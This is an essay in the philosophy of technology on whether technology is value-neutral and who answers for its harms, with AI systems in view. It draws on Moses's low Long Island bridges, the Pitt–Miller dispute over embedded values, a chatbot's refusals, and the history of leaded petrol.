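# Is Technology Neutral? The Dispute over AI Systems and the Foreseeing of Their Social Effects

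## The claim that technology is neutral, and what is disputed in it

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that technical objects contain no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. It belongs to an old and common view of technology as a set of tools that add to what people can do, while people decide how to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives this view as a plausible reason why the ethics of technology became a separate subject only in the twentieth century. Writers since antiquity had seen that people could misuse new powers, but the blame usually went to the users. Philosophers have since attacked the thesis, and most now seem to think that technology is value-laden in some way.

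In artificial intelligence, the claim that technology is neutral bears on who is responsible for harm. A developer builds an AI system, a deployer puts it into service and a user operates it. If the system is neutral, the user seems the natural person to blame.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a version of the neutrality claim in the company's newsletter, The Batch (2025), during that February's AI summit in Paris. Ng called the idea of "laptop safety" obviously flawed because a laptop's safety depends on what its owner does with it, and argued that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is likewise "neither safe nor unsafe". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026) reports a related view that Huang, the chipmaker's chief executive, expressed in June 2026. Huang expects society to adapt to AI as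 it did to cars, which people portrayed as killers of children until there were sidewalks and crosswalks and children stopped playing in the street. The changes in this example are all to streets and habits rather than to cars, though Huang also accepts a need for some regulation and safety standards.

On the other side, the science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, called the neutrality thesis nonsensical and said it suits researchers who want to work on interesting problems without having to worry about ethics. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, complained that almost no one asks what purpose AI should serve. According to the summary above that essay, AI reflects the values, ideologies and interests of those who finance and regulate it.

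Some people call AI a tool without taking part in this dispute. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, wrote that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use" in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced. He meant that AI is useful and that Linux developers may use it, and he did not discuss blame.

### Three claims in one slogan

In his essay *On Good and Evil* (2023), written for the OEB conference, the philosopher Luciano Floridi recalled a conversation with an expert who began with the common-sense remark that AI is neutral. The expert concluded that the only problem was misuse, and that the scientists and engineers were innocent, or at least not guilty. The value-neutrality thesis is about objects, so this conclusion also requires a claim about people, that makers are not responsible for what users do (the users-alone claim). Defenders of makers often add that the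 social effects of a technology cannot be foreseen, so nobody can be blamed for missing them (the unforeseeability claim).

A person can hold any one of these and reject the other two. For example, a cutler may believe that a kitchen knife is sharpened steel with no values in it, but also think it wrong to sell the knife to a man who is shouting threats at a neighbour. If the man then stabbed the neighbour, the cutler would not claim to be surprised. This cutler accepts the value-neutrality thesis but rejects the other two.

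A manufacturer of lock-picking kits might admit that its picks favour secret entry, since they open a door without its key and leave no mark, whether the buyer is a burglar, a hobbyist or a tenant who has lost the key. The kit then has an embedded value, which is a value that an object serves because of how someone designed it, whatever a particular user intends. The manufacturer also knows that some buyers will burgle houses. The only claim it can still make is the users-alone claim, arguing that the burglar alone is responsible for the burglary because a burglar is an adult who knows the law and chooses to break it.

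A rival manufacturer might disagree about that and pay into a fund for burgled households. But suppose cheap kits lead insurers to drop homes with ordinary locks, and landlords respond by fitting electronic locks that record when each tenant comes and goes. The rival could then make the unforeseeability claim on its own, saying in good conscience that nobody could have predicted this chain of events and nobody deserves blame for missing it.

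So whether a technology carries values does not settle whether its maker is to blame. Several people who speak of AI as a tool recognise this. Ng goes on to say in his letter that developers have a responsibility to avoid building harmful applications and to discourage people from putting even good products to harmful use, which rejects the claim that users alone are responsible. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, told Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2024, in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that tools have no independent values, and concluded that "we need to be responsible developers". Luise Freese accepts a form of the neutrality thesis without excusing anyone. In *Technology does not contain its politics* (2026), she argued that the same AI capability could support a society with less work and better public services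 or one in which a few companies own the productive infrastructure, depending on who owns the technology, who governs it and who can refuse it.

### What an object could contain

Some of the disagreement about the thesis comes from the word "independent" in Li's sentence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that living things have values because they must keep themselves alive, while an AI system has no such drive and so has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. It adds that AI systems can take on and carry out the values of their designers or users. A critic of neutrality can agree with all of this. A speed bump has no values of its own, but it slows traffic because a planner preferred slow traffic. The claim that AI has no values of its own therefore doesn't settle whether it has embedded ones.

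Whether a technology is neutral also depends largely on what counts as the technology. In a statement for the US Senate, Ng distinguished technologies, such as the electric motor, from applications, such as a blender or an electric car that contains one, and said that regulators should deal with the applications. In his 2025 letter, he concedes that some products are unsafe because of how they are built, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. For AI, this raises the question of whether a finished chatbot is more like the motor or the aeroplane.

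The claim that technology is neutral is strongest for the most abstract work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses (2026)* describes how people apply it to theoretical computer science. They argue that the halting theorem, which proves that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop, is mathematics, and that mathematics is value-free. The paper replies with results that concern ethical matters, such as differential privacy (a mathematical guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person) and proofs about what a fair algorithm can and cannot achieve. These examples show that values guide which questions theorists ask and which definitions they choose, but not that the halting theorem itself contains a value.

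Critics can more easily dispute the claim of neutrality when it is applied to research goals. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* lists "Presuming Value-Neutrality" among the traps in setting research aims, citing attempts to define a universal, purely formal measure of intelligence as examples. On this account, intelligence is like health in that defining it involves judging which abilities are desirable.

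Critics of the neutrality claim can also overreach. Ball's main evidence is an interview in which Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said that the company's AI reduces the economic power of humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters and raises that of working-class voters with vocational training. This is good evidence of what one maker expects and perhaps welcomes. But a value is embedded in the software only if some feature of the software produces the effect, and Ball does not identify one.

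The historian Melvin Kranzberg took a well-known position between "neutral" and "value-laden" in a 1985 address. His first law of technology is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Kranzberg meant that technologies have effects far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different settings. His example was the insecticide DDT, which Western countries restricted because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it against malaria. Despite the law's wording, a defender of the value-neutrality thesis could accept nearly all of it, because an effect that varies with the setting need not be a value in the object.

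Floridi takes a stronger position. He argues that values always pull on technologies, because people design them for some uses and users rather than others, and that a technology looks neutral only when these pulls balance. He compares it to a ball that lies still because two equal forces pull it in opposite directions, rather than because no force acts on it. He calls such objects "double-charged". The charges can be very unequal. A child's blunt butter knife could hardly kill anyone, whereas a bayonet is long and sharp enough to reach the heart but spreads butter poorly. Designers can shift the balance, as they did with microwave ovens that stop when the door opens, and Floridi bases their responsibility on this partial control.

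This also bears on the phrase "dual use", said of technologies with both civilian and military (or good and bad) applications. Ball takes the phrase to imply that technology is neutral. Floridi treats it as a plain fact about applications that settles nothing in ethics, and that seems right, since a bayonet and a butter knife both have two uses. The weak point of the double-charge view is that Floridi gives no method for weighing the charges. He allows that a supporter and a critic of nuclear power could both call it double-charged while disagreeing about which way it leans. He also holds that digital technologies, when properly designed, lean heavily towards good, but the analogy doesn't support that claim, and only evidence about particular systems could. A defender of neutrality will also answer that the bayonet's fitness for killing is a physical fact and that the evil lies in the killing.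 The philosophers Joseph Pitt and Boaz Miller take opposite sides on this point.

### Foreseeing harm and answering for it

The claim that technology's social effects are unforeseeable has support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which notes that the consequences of technological decisions typically emerge at the level of a whole society, far from the people who decided, and are almost impossible to foresee or to trace to a particular decision. But an unforeseen harm may still have been foreseeable. A harm is *foreseen* if somebody predicted it, *foreseeable* if a careful maker could have predicted it with what was then known, whether or not anybody did, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it at the time.

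Whether a maker could have foreseen a harm depends partly on the date. A burglary by a new method may be unforeseeable the first time, but not the tenth. It also depends on the standard of care, since a maker who never checked cannot plead ignorance of what checking would have shown. A prediction does not by itself make a harm foreseeable, because critics predict many harms that never happen, and one has to ask what reason the maker had to believe this one. Makers can usually foresee a kind of event rather than a particular one. A lock-pick manufacturer cannot name the house that will be burgled but can be sure that there will be one. For the same reason, misuse, meaning use against the maker's stated purpose or rules, is often foreseeable. Anyone who judges such cases afterwards has to account for hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable once it is known to have happened.

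Responsibility also has two senses. The backward-looking sense concerns who deserves blame for a harm. Philosophers usually set three conditions for blame: the person was free to act otherwise, knew or could have known what would follow, and helped to cause the harm. The claim that only users are responsible is basically an argument about causation, since it holds that a user's free choice breaks the link between maker and harm. The claim that the effects were unforeseeable is an argument about knowledge. The forward-looking sense concerns who has a duty to prevent the next harm, and it does not require fault. The rival manufacturer who could not have guessed what insurers and landlords would do is blameless for the first year, but still has to decide what to sell in the second. Several philosophers of engineering, including Michael Davis and Neelke Doorn, think this sense suits their subject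 better than blame does. However, it faces the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known.

Blame is even harder to assign when many people contribute. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The contractor who rated its answers saw a few hundred exchanges and could not know the overall effect. An engineer suspected a fault but had no authority to delay the release. The executive who had that authority never heard about the suspicion, and the clinic that deployed the chatbot had bought a finished product. Each of them fails at least one of the three conditions, so a serious harm may have no single culprit. One response is to redesign the institution so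 that such suspicions reach someone who can act on them. Davis maintains that individual engineers can still take responsibility, and that many do.

### Where the choices enter an AI model

To work out who contributed what to a model, one needs to know the stages of making it. First the developer gathers *data*, such as text, images or records of past court cases. Next comes the *objective*, the quantity that the developer trains or tunes the system to increase. For a language model this is at first success in predicting how a passage of text continues. Training strengthens the internal connections that led to a good prediction and weakens those that led to a bad one. In *further training on human judgements*, people compare or grade the model's answers, usually under the developer's guidelines, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they preferred (a common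 method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Last comes *deployment*, where a company decides who may use the system, for what, and with which instructions, filters and warnings. Simpler systems, such as a score that ranks defendants by risk, may skip the human grading but still need data, an objective and a deployment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment (2026)* argues that companies and researchers are doing philosophy whenever they choose training data, set up a model's architecture and, above all, run RLHF. RLHF weakens the comparison with an electric motor, because it builds somebody's view of which answers are better into the product. One might still call a model trained only to predict text general-purpose machinery, since it will continue a sermon or a threat.

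"Neutral" also has a separate sense, political even-handedness, which means treating opposed political views alike in a system's answers, for instance by making equally good cases for and against a higher minimum wage. A developer who wants this has to decide which views count as opposed, which questions have a factual answer, and whether equal length is equal treatment. An even-handed chatbot is therefore an example of embedded value, in this case fairness between political opponents. Someone who strictly holds the value-neutrality thesis could not praise the chatbot itself for its fairness, or fault another for its slant, because on that view only what people do with a chatbot can be good or bad.

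## Robert Moses's bridges: can an object embody values?

The best-known example of an embedded value is a set of low bridges on Long Island, east of New York City. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner noted that many overpasses above the island's parkways (landscaped roads for pleasure driving) leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had about two hundred of them built low to keep twelve-foot-tall buses off the parkways. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's much-admired public park, but poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not take the same road. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

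Winner wanted to show that an object's design can settle a political question before anyone uses the object. Drivers who pass under the bridges need not share Moses's prejudices or know of them. If the story is true, the exclusion comes from the bridges' height rather than from any use of them, and the value-neutrality thesis looks false. Winner did not think such effects require bad intent. His essay also discusses buildings, buses and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life through neglect, and a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and so suited only large farms. The number of California tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though nobody had designed the machine for that purpose. The bridges are the example that readers remember and that later scholars have challenged.

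### What the evidence shows about Moses

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described stopping his car to measure a bridge with a yardstick, finding eleven feet at the curb, and realising "what the old son of a gun had done". Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, so the direct evidence of Moses's intention is Shapiro's account, given decades after the event.

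Joerges got a more ordinary explanation from American civil engineers. Parkways across the country excluded commercial vehicles, including buses, so building a bridge tall enough for a bus would have cost more and served nobody. The one exception he found was the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long dispute. Joerges added that people could reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads, and that a railway had served the island since 1877. He still called Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel".

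The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same journal issue and printed a bus timetable. They had considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published" (quoted by Berry, 2015, on a mailing list for historians of computing). However, a timetable printed in 1999 cannot show where buses could run in 1930. Woolgar and Cooper did not think anyone could establish Moses's motives, and called the story "a form of urban legend". Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, rejected the label because urban legends have no known author and almost never any traceable documents, whereas this story has both.

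Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, also doubted the story until he measured the bridges. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, reports that he compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 structures on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. Their eastbound clearance averages 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four have less than eight feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella concluded in 2017 that Shapiro appeared to be right.

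His comparison undercuts Joerges's remark that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner, but it does not rule out cost as the reason the bridges were low. The historian Kenneth Jackson told the Post that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had attributed their height to cost. It is also unclear what building these bridges even lower would have achieved if bridges on the other parkways were already too low for a twelve-foot bus.

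Moses probably wanted the bridges to keep buses out, since an insider's testimony, the unusual clearances and the railway veto all point that way. It is less certain whether he was thinking of race, class or a quiet road through parkland, though Shapiro did tell Caro that black groups who chartered buses found it very hard to get the permits buses needed to enter Jones Beach.

The bridges probably had little effect while the rules kept buses off the parkways. Permits, fares and the missing railway branch also kept people away, and Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare deterred low-income families. The bridges matter more when somebody breaks or changes the rule. A legislature could quickly lift the ban on buses, but the bridges would still stop them. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the parkways as a physical constraint that enforces a legal one, and cites a 2018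 crash in which a coach carrying students hit a low overpass and dozens of people were hurt.

### Pitt's case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt holds that the bridges could not contain Moses's values even if Caro is right in every detail. Pitt's 2014 essay "Guns don't kill, people kill" is a rare explicit defence of a thesis that many people simply assume. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

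1. If technical objects contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the objects.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from technical objects.
3. Therefore technical objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the claim that nobody can identify the values in an object, Pitt challenges readers to find them in the drawings for one of Moses's overpasses. A reader could point to the height marked beside an arrow, but that is a number, and the drawings also give a number for the depth of the roadbed. Pitt asks on what principle the height counts as Moses's value and the depth does not. The values are no easier to find in the finished bridge, which consists of bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

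He adds that one object can mean different things to different people. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, his university, is a sign of prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain. An object can also have effects its designer didn't want. If bus makers had seen an opportunity and sold buses low enough to pass under the bridges, black New Yorkers could have ridden them to the beach.

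The word "trivial" is in the conclusion because engineers weigh values as they work. An engineer considering a cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings must decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which depends on how much safety matters compared with money. Pitt accepts this but replies that all human decisions involve values, so calling the ceiling value-laden only repeats that fact.

Pitt also has a moral worry that people who find values in objects will use the objects as an excuse. He says "you can't blame the machine" for a shooting, because the gunman chooses to pull the trigger.

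Miller attacks both premises. One requires that people be able to identify the values, and he objects that embedded values often work because nobody notices them. A law against black visitors at the beach would probably have met opposition, but people took a low bridge to be ordinary engineering. Heyndels (2023) answers in *Technology and Neutrality* that a value can be hard to notice and still be identifiable. For example, a programmer might be able to tell from the code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Heyndels seems right, but this leaves open whether anyone can identify values in objects at all.

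Heyndels argues that an object can embody values, and that Pitt's challenge works only if a bridge is nothing more than a physical object. A drawing of a hammer, read purely as lengths and masses, does not show that hammers are for driving nails or that a hammer whose head flies off is a bad one, yet nobody concludes that hammers have no function. Biologists and engineers routinely identify functions by asking what a part contributes to a larger system or why it exists. An investigator can look for a value-laden function in the same way, using design records, testimony and comparison with similar objects. Campanella's survey of clearances is evidence of this sort.

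Pitt could still say that people assign functions to things, so the value belongs to the people. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "contain". Both sides can agree that the bridges are too low for buses and that Moses may have chosen their height to keep buses out. If he did, that is enough for the bridges to embody a value.

### Dikes, guns and fishing boats

Other critics of neutrality have looked for clearer examples than the bridges. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller discusses, require that an embedded value come from an object's own physical properties. By their standard, a rare stamp embodies no value, because rarity is not a physical property. A sea dike does embody a value, they argue, because its function is to protect people from flooding, and safety from flooding is itself a value. A knife's function is to cut, which can be described without mentioning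 the good or evil it serves.

This is persuasive for dikes, and would be for smoke alarms and lifeboats, but it covers few other things. An overpass's function is to carry one road over another, which has nothing to do with who can get to the beach. Anyone who thinks Moses's bridges embody racism has to argue from those particular bridges and their history, as Winner did.

Peter-Paul Verbeek challenges the slogan about guns. He argues that a gun changes the situation by making the person holding it a potential gunman and the opponent a potential victim. When someone is shot, he attributes agency to the shooter and the gun together, although he does not deny human responsibility. Miller sympathises with this approach but doubts that it will convince a sceptic. He carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. By contrast,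 Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger.

Two such different experiences cannot establish what guns in general do to people. Comparing how large groups behave with and without guns would provide better evidence. But even a large difference would only show that guns influence behaviour. Hot weather may influence behaviour too, and nobody thinks it contains values.

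David Morrow argues that technology can cause harm by making some options easier to choose. As John Danaher explains in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Morrow takes neutrality to mean that a new technology can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences about its use, or if decent people use it in ignorance. Morrow then describes harms that fit neither condition. Fishermen with rods can hardly empty a sea, but industrial equipment makes a huge catch easy. Each fisherman then takes more, as a decent person with a living to earn might, and the fish stock collapses. Similarly, instant entertainment makes it easier to put off whatever would do a person more good in the long run.

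Danaher objects that a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He also notes that technology can make good outcomes easier to achieve, for example by helping people monitor an agreement. The objection has some force, but a single fisherman who holds back saves very few fish, so blaming the fishermen one by one does not account for the whole loss. Morrow's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that users alone are responsible for harm. It is weaker against Pitt, who could accept all of it and still deny that a fishing boat contains a value, since the harm comes from the number of boats and the lack of an enforced quota.

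### Miller's test for an embedded value

Under a test Miller calls the Values-Principle, an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively and those features have no other reasonable justification. His clearest example is the city bench with high bars between the seats. A flat bench would let homeless people lie down. The bars prevent this, and Miller thinks that is their purpose.

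The principle also supplies the rule Pitt asked for. The depth of a roadbed has an ordinary engineering reason, while on Winner's account the overpasses were built low only to stop buses.

Miller presents the principle as sufficient but not necessary, so an object that fails the test may still embody a value. He mentions early colour film, which reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly. Photo laboratories calibrated it with a picture of a white woman. The film does not meet the test, but Miller thinks it reveals its makers' assumptions about who their customers were.

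The difficult part of the test is "no other reasonable justification". A city council could say that the bars give elderly people something to push against when they stand up. Makers can nearly always find such a reason, and judging whether it is reasonable may itself involve values. Evidence can help, for instance if the council put bars only on benches near a homeless shelter. The principle thus turns Pitt's challenge into a question people can investigate, though they may not always agree on the answer.

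If the story about Moses is false, the principle loses an example but is not refuted, because it only states what follows when its conditions hold. Miller takes no side on the history and treats Winner's account as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels goes further and argues that because Pitt claims objects *cannot* embody values, one possible counterexample is enough to refute him, even an imaginary racist bridge. The logic is correct, but a thesis with only imaginary exceptions would still be a good guide to real objects. The critics therefore need real cases, and the benches and dikes are better ones than the bridges.

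The bridges may fail Miller's test even if Shapiro told the truth. Low bridges were cheaper, and the rules already kept tall vehicles off the parkways, so there were reasonable justifications for the height, whatever else Moses had in mind. The test then doesn't settle whether the bridges embody a value, and the case that they do has to rest on testimony about his purpose.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long built objects last. When Moses built the parkways, racial segregation was widespread in the United States. Opinion and law have since changed enormously, but the bridges are still just as low. Similarly, the New York subway's stairs and narrow platforms exclude many disabled people, and fixing this fully would mean digging much of it up again.

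He finds the same durability in old software. As of 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. In 2015 a single 30-year-old Commodore Amiga ran the air conditioning at nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Replacing it would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million. Organisations keep such systems partly because the people who understood them have left, and a new system might lack some forgotten but necessary correction.

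Laws and customs can also outlive their makers, so durability is not unique to objects, but Miller's argument does not require it to be. Winner compares technical innovations to acts of legislation that shape public life for generations. Few people would call it trivial to say that a segregation law expresses a value, even though the law is a product of human decisions.

Miller replies that makers use neutrality as an excuse too. Arms companies and dealers say they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. He later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". The possibility of abuse therefore counts equally against both positions, since makers can blame users if tools are neutral, just as users can blame tools that embody values.

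Miller goes too far with his example of death camps. He argues that if the value-neutrality thesis were true, a death camp would have to have both good and bad uses, and an engineer would have to weigh them against each other. But the thesis doesn't require an object to have both. Pitt could say that every realistic use of a gas chamber built for people is murder, and that it is wrong to build one. It is easier to accept Miller's more modest claim that engineers who believe their work is neutral tend to leave moral questions to the users, and so may never ask what the object is for.

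### A chatbot that refuses

Miller's principle can be applied to a common behaviour of AI products, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas. The refusal's function is to withhold help from a would-be poisoner, which is clearly value-laden. The relevant features are the model's weights, the stored numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, which the developer adjusted through further training on human judgements. Without that training the model might well answer, so the function needs some such adjustment. The developer may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but those are motives for wanting the refusal and do not give the adjustment another function.

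By this test the chatbot embodies safety as a value, even if a chemistry teacher finds the refusal a nuisance. Nobody can point to the refusal in the weights like the bars on a bench, because training spreads its changes over many numbers that also affect other answers. But the developer can ask the model the same questions before and after the training and compare the answers.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, deny that values can be embedded in AI at all. On their account, a value is something that people regard as important, and its meaning shifts as they reinterpret it. They argue that code cannot contain values because it is a series of zeros and ones. Van de Poel (2020) distinguished the values embedded in an AI system from the values realised when people use it. Johnson and Verdicchio object that this leaves unclear whether the embedded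 values are supposed to be in the code. They prefer to study a sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people and organisations around it.

Their best example comes from an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers pay extra to reach young women, so showing them the advertisement cost more, and a system designed to spend advertisers' money efficiently showed it to more men. The bias came from the code combined with an auction and the wishes of other advertisers.

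This is convincing about the advertisement, and under Miller's principle that code does not contain a preference for men either, because keeping costs down is an ordinary commercial reason for it. The refusal is different because a developer put it there deliberately. The argument from zeros and ones is also close to Pitt's challenge about the blueprint, and Heyndels's reply about functions applies to both. Johnson and Verdicchio's remark about shifting meanings is more useful here. People's idea of what counts as dangerous help may change within a year, but the old interpretation stays in the weights until somebody retrains the model.

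How long that takes depends on who controls the weights. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace the model for all users in a day, much faster than anyone could replace a concrete bridge. One of Miller's own examples is a new iPhone that automatically smoothed away wrinkles in selfies. People complained about it in September 2018, and by the end of the month the press was reporting that Apple was working on a fix. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies, but the refusal may still disappear, because anyone with a copy and some skill can train it away.

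Miller's point about lost knowledge applies more strongly to AI models than to old software. A patient programmer can work out what a forgotten function does by reading it, but even the people who trained a neural network cannot simply read its behaviour from the weights. Retraining to remove one fault may introduce another, and it may also break products that other companies have built on the model. An ordinary user cannot retrain the model at all, so for them the refusal is about as fixed as a bridge.

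Durability is a weaker reason to care about embedded values in hosted software than in bridges, but it was never the only reason. A slanted chatbot may answer millions of people even if its developer corrects it after a week. The ease of retraining also makes a developer's position worse in one respect. Moses could not have raised two hundred bridges cheaply if he had changed his mind, whereas a developer that knows its model serves a bad value, and could retrain it, chooses to keep that value for as long as it leaves the model unchanged.

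## Leaded petrol and CFCs: a harm that was predicted and one that was not

The dispute over Moses's bridges is mostly about what he intended, but nobody suspects Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who worked for General Motors (GM), of intending harm. In the early 1920s he led the work that put lead into petrol, and by 1930 he had helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. Leaded petrol poisoned people around the world for decades, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A chemist described the danger of leaded petrol to the US government before it went on sale, but nobody described the danger of CFCs until 1974, thirty years after Midgley died. The inventor and his employer were the same in both cases, so the main difference is what people could have known at the time.

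### The warnings about lead

Petrol engines of the time were prone to knock, in which part of the fuel exploded at the wrong time. This reduced power and limited how far designers could compress the fuel. Midgley's team found that adding a little tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, prevented knock. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, the historians Rosner and Markowitz (1985) used government archives to reconstruct what officials and companies knew about the additive.

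In October 1922, less than four months before the first sales, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to linger low over busy streets, and mentioned several serious poisonings in early production. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont, GM's partner, about the risk to the public. Midgley replied that the question had been seriously considered but that there were no experimental data. The companies were still confident that lead would be undetectable in an average street.

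GM then paid for a study by the US Bureau of Mines. Under the 1923 terms, the Bureau could report its final conclusions fairly freely. A year later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, obtained the right to approve whatever the Bureau published.

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. The New York Times later counted more than 300 cases of poisoning in two years at DuPont's plant in Deepwater. Workers there spoke of "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. Midgley blamed carelessness. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he could do so every day without risk, although he had gone to Florida about a year earlier to recover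 from lead poisoning.

These deaths were limited evidence of the danger to the public, because the workers had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead, while the public would breathe small amounts of lead dust from exhausts. The main evidence about exhaust was the Bureau of Mines study, which found no lead poisoning in its animals. The Bureau released it the day after the fifth death. Cecil Drinker, editor of the Journal of Industrial Hygiene, called the study inadequate. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected to GM's funding and thought the experimental conditions could not show whether exhaust endangered the public.

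Henderson's case against leaded petrol did not depend on the factory deaths. In a speech of April 1925, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes, he predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Inhaled lead produces different symptoms from swallowed lead, and Henderson thought that 999 in 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise them, according to a passage that *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reprints. Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard and a leading authority on industrial lead, argued that no lead industry had ever lost all its dangers, even under strict supervision. She asked "how are you going to control the whole country?", since a company might make one factory safer but nobody could supervise every street.

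### Who had to prove what

Cumming called companies, unions and scientists to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. He had little power to act, since no federal law let the Public Health Service stop shipments of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group, rejected that description, saying the additive had killed 11 men and poisoned 149.

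Henderson complained in a letter to the Bureau of Mines that the authorities had never prohibited anything until it had killed a number of people. He hoped that in future nobody could introduce such a substance "until it is proved harmless". The opposite rule, that a substance should be allowed until it is proved harmful, had support well beyond industry. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also, unknown to the public, a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of sales should have brought some poisonings to light.

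But if Henderson was right about doctors, the statistics would have looked the same whether or not leaded petrol was poisoning anyone. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that researchers could not widely measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Demanding proof of harm in 1925 therefore meant allowing sales for about forty years.

Henderson's rule also has a problem, because nobody can prove a substance harmless in every use. Hayhurst admitted privately that he sympathised with a colleague who held that lead did not belong in the human body, but he thought the same reasoning would rule out petrol itself and a thousand other hazards of modern life. That is a good objection to banning every untested novelty, but a weaker one in the case of lead, which physicians already knew to be a slow, cumulative poison. Lead was also not the only cure for knock. *Ethyl lead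 gas history* calls the executives' claim that there was no alternative false, and Midgley himself had earlier promoted blends of petrol and alcohol.

After the conference the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and a committee that Cumming appointed examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. Seven months after the conference, the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel under proper regulation. Its members also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and they urged Congress to pay for further research, which never took place. Robert Kehoe, a scientific consultant to the industry, ran later studies with industry funding and reported no evidence of a hazard.

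The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved towards Henderson's rule in 1972, when it proposed a limit on lead in petrol, reasoning that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that few published studies then supported the limit and that few scientists would back it in public. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

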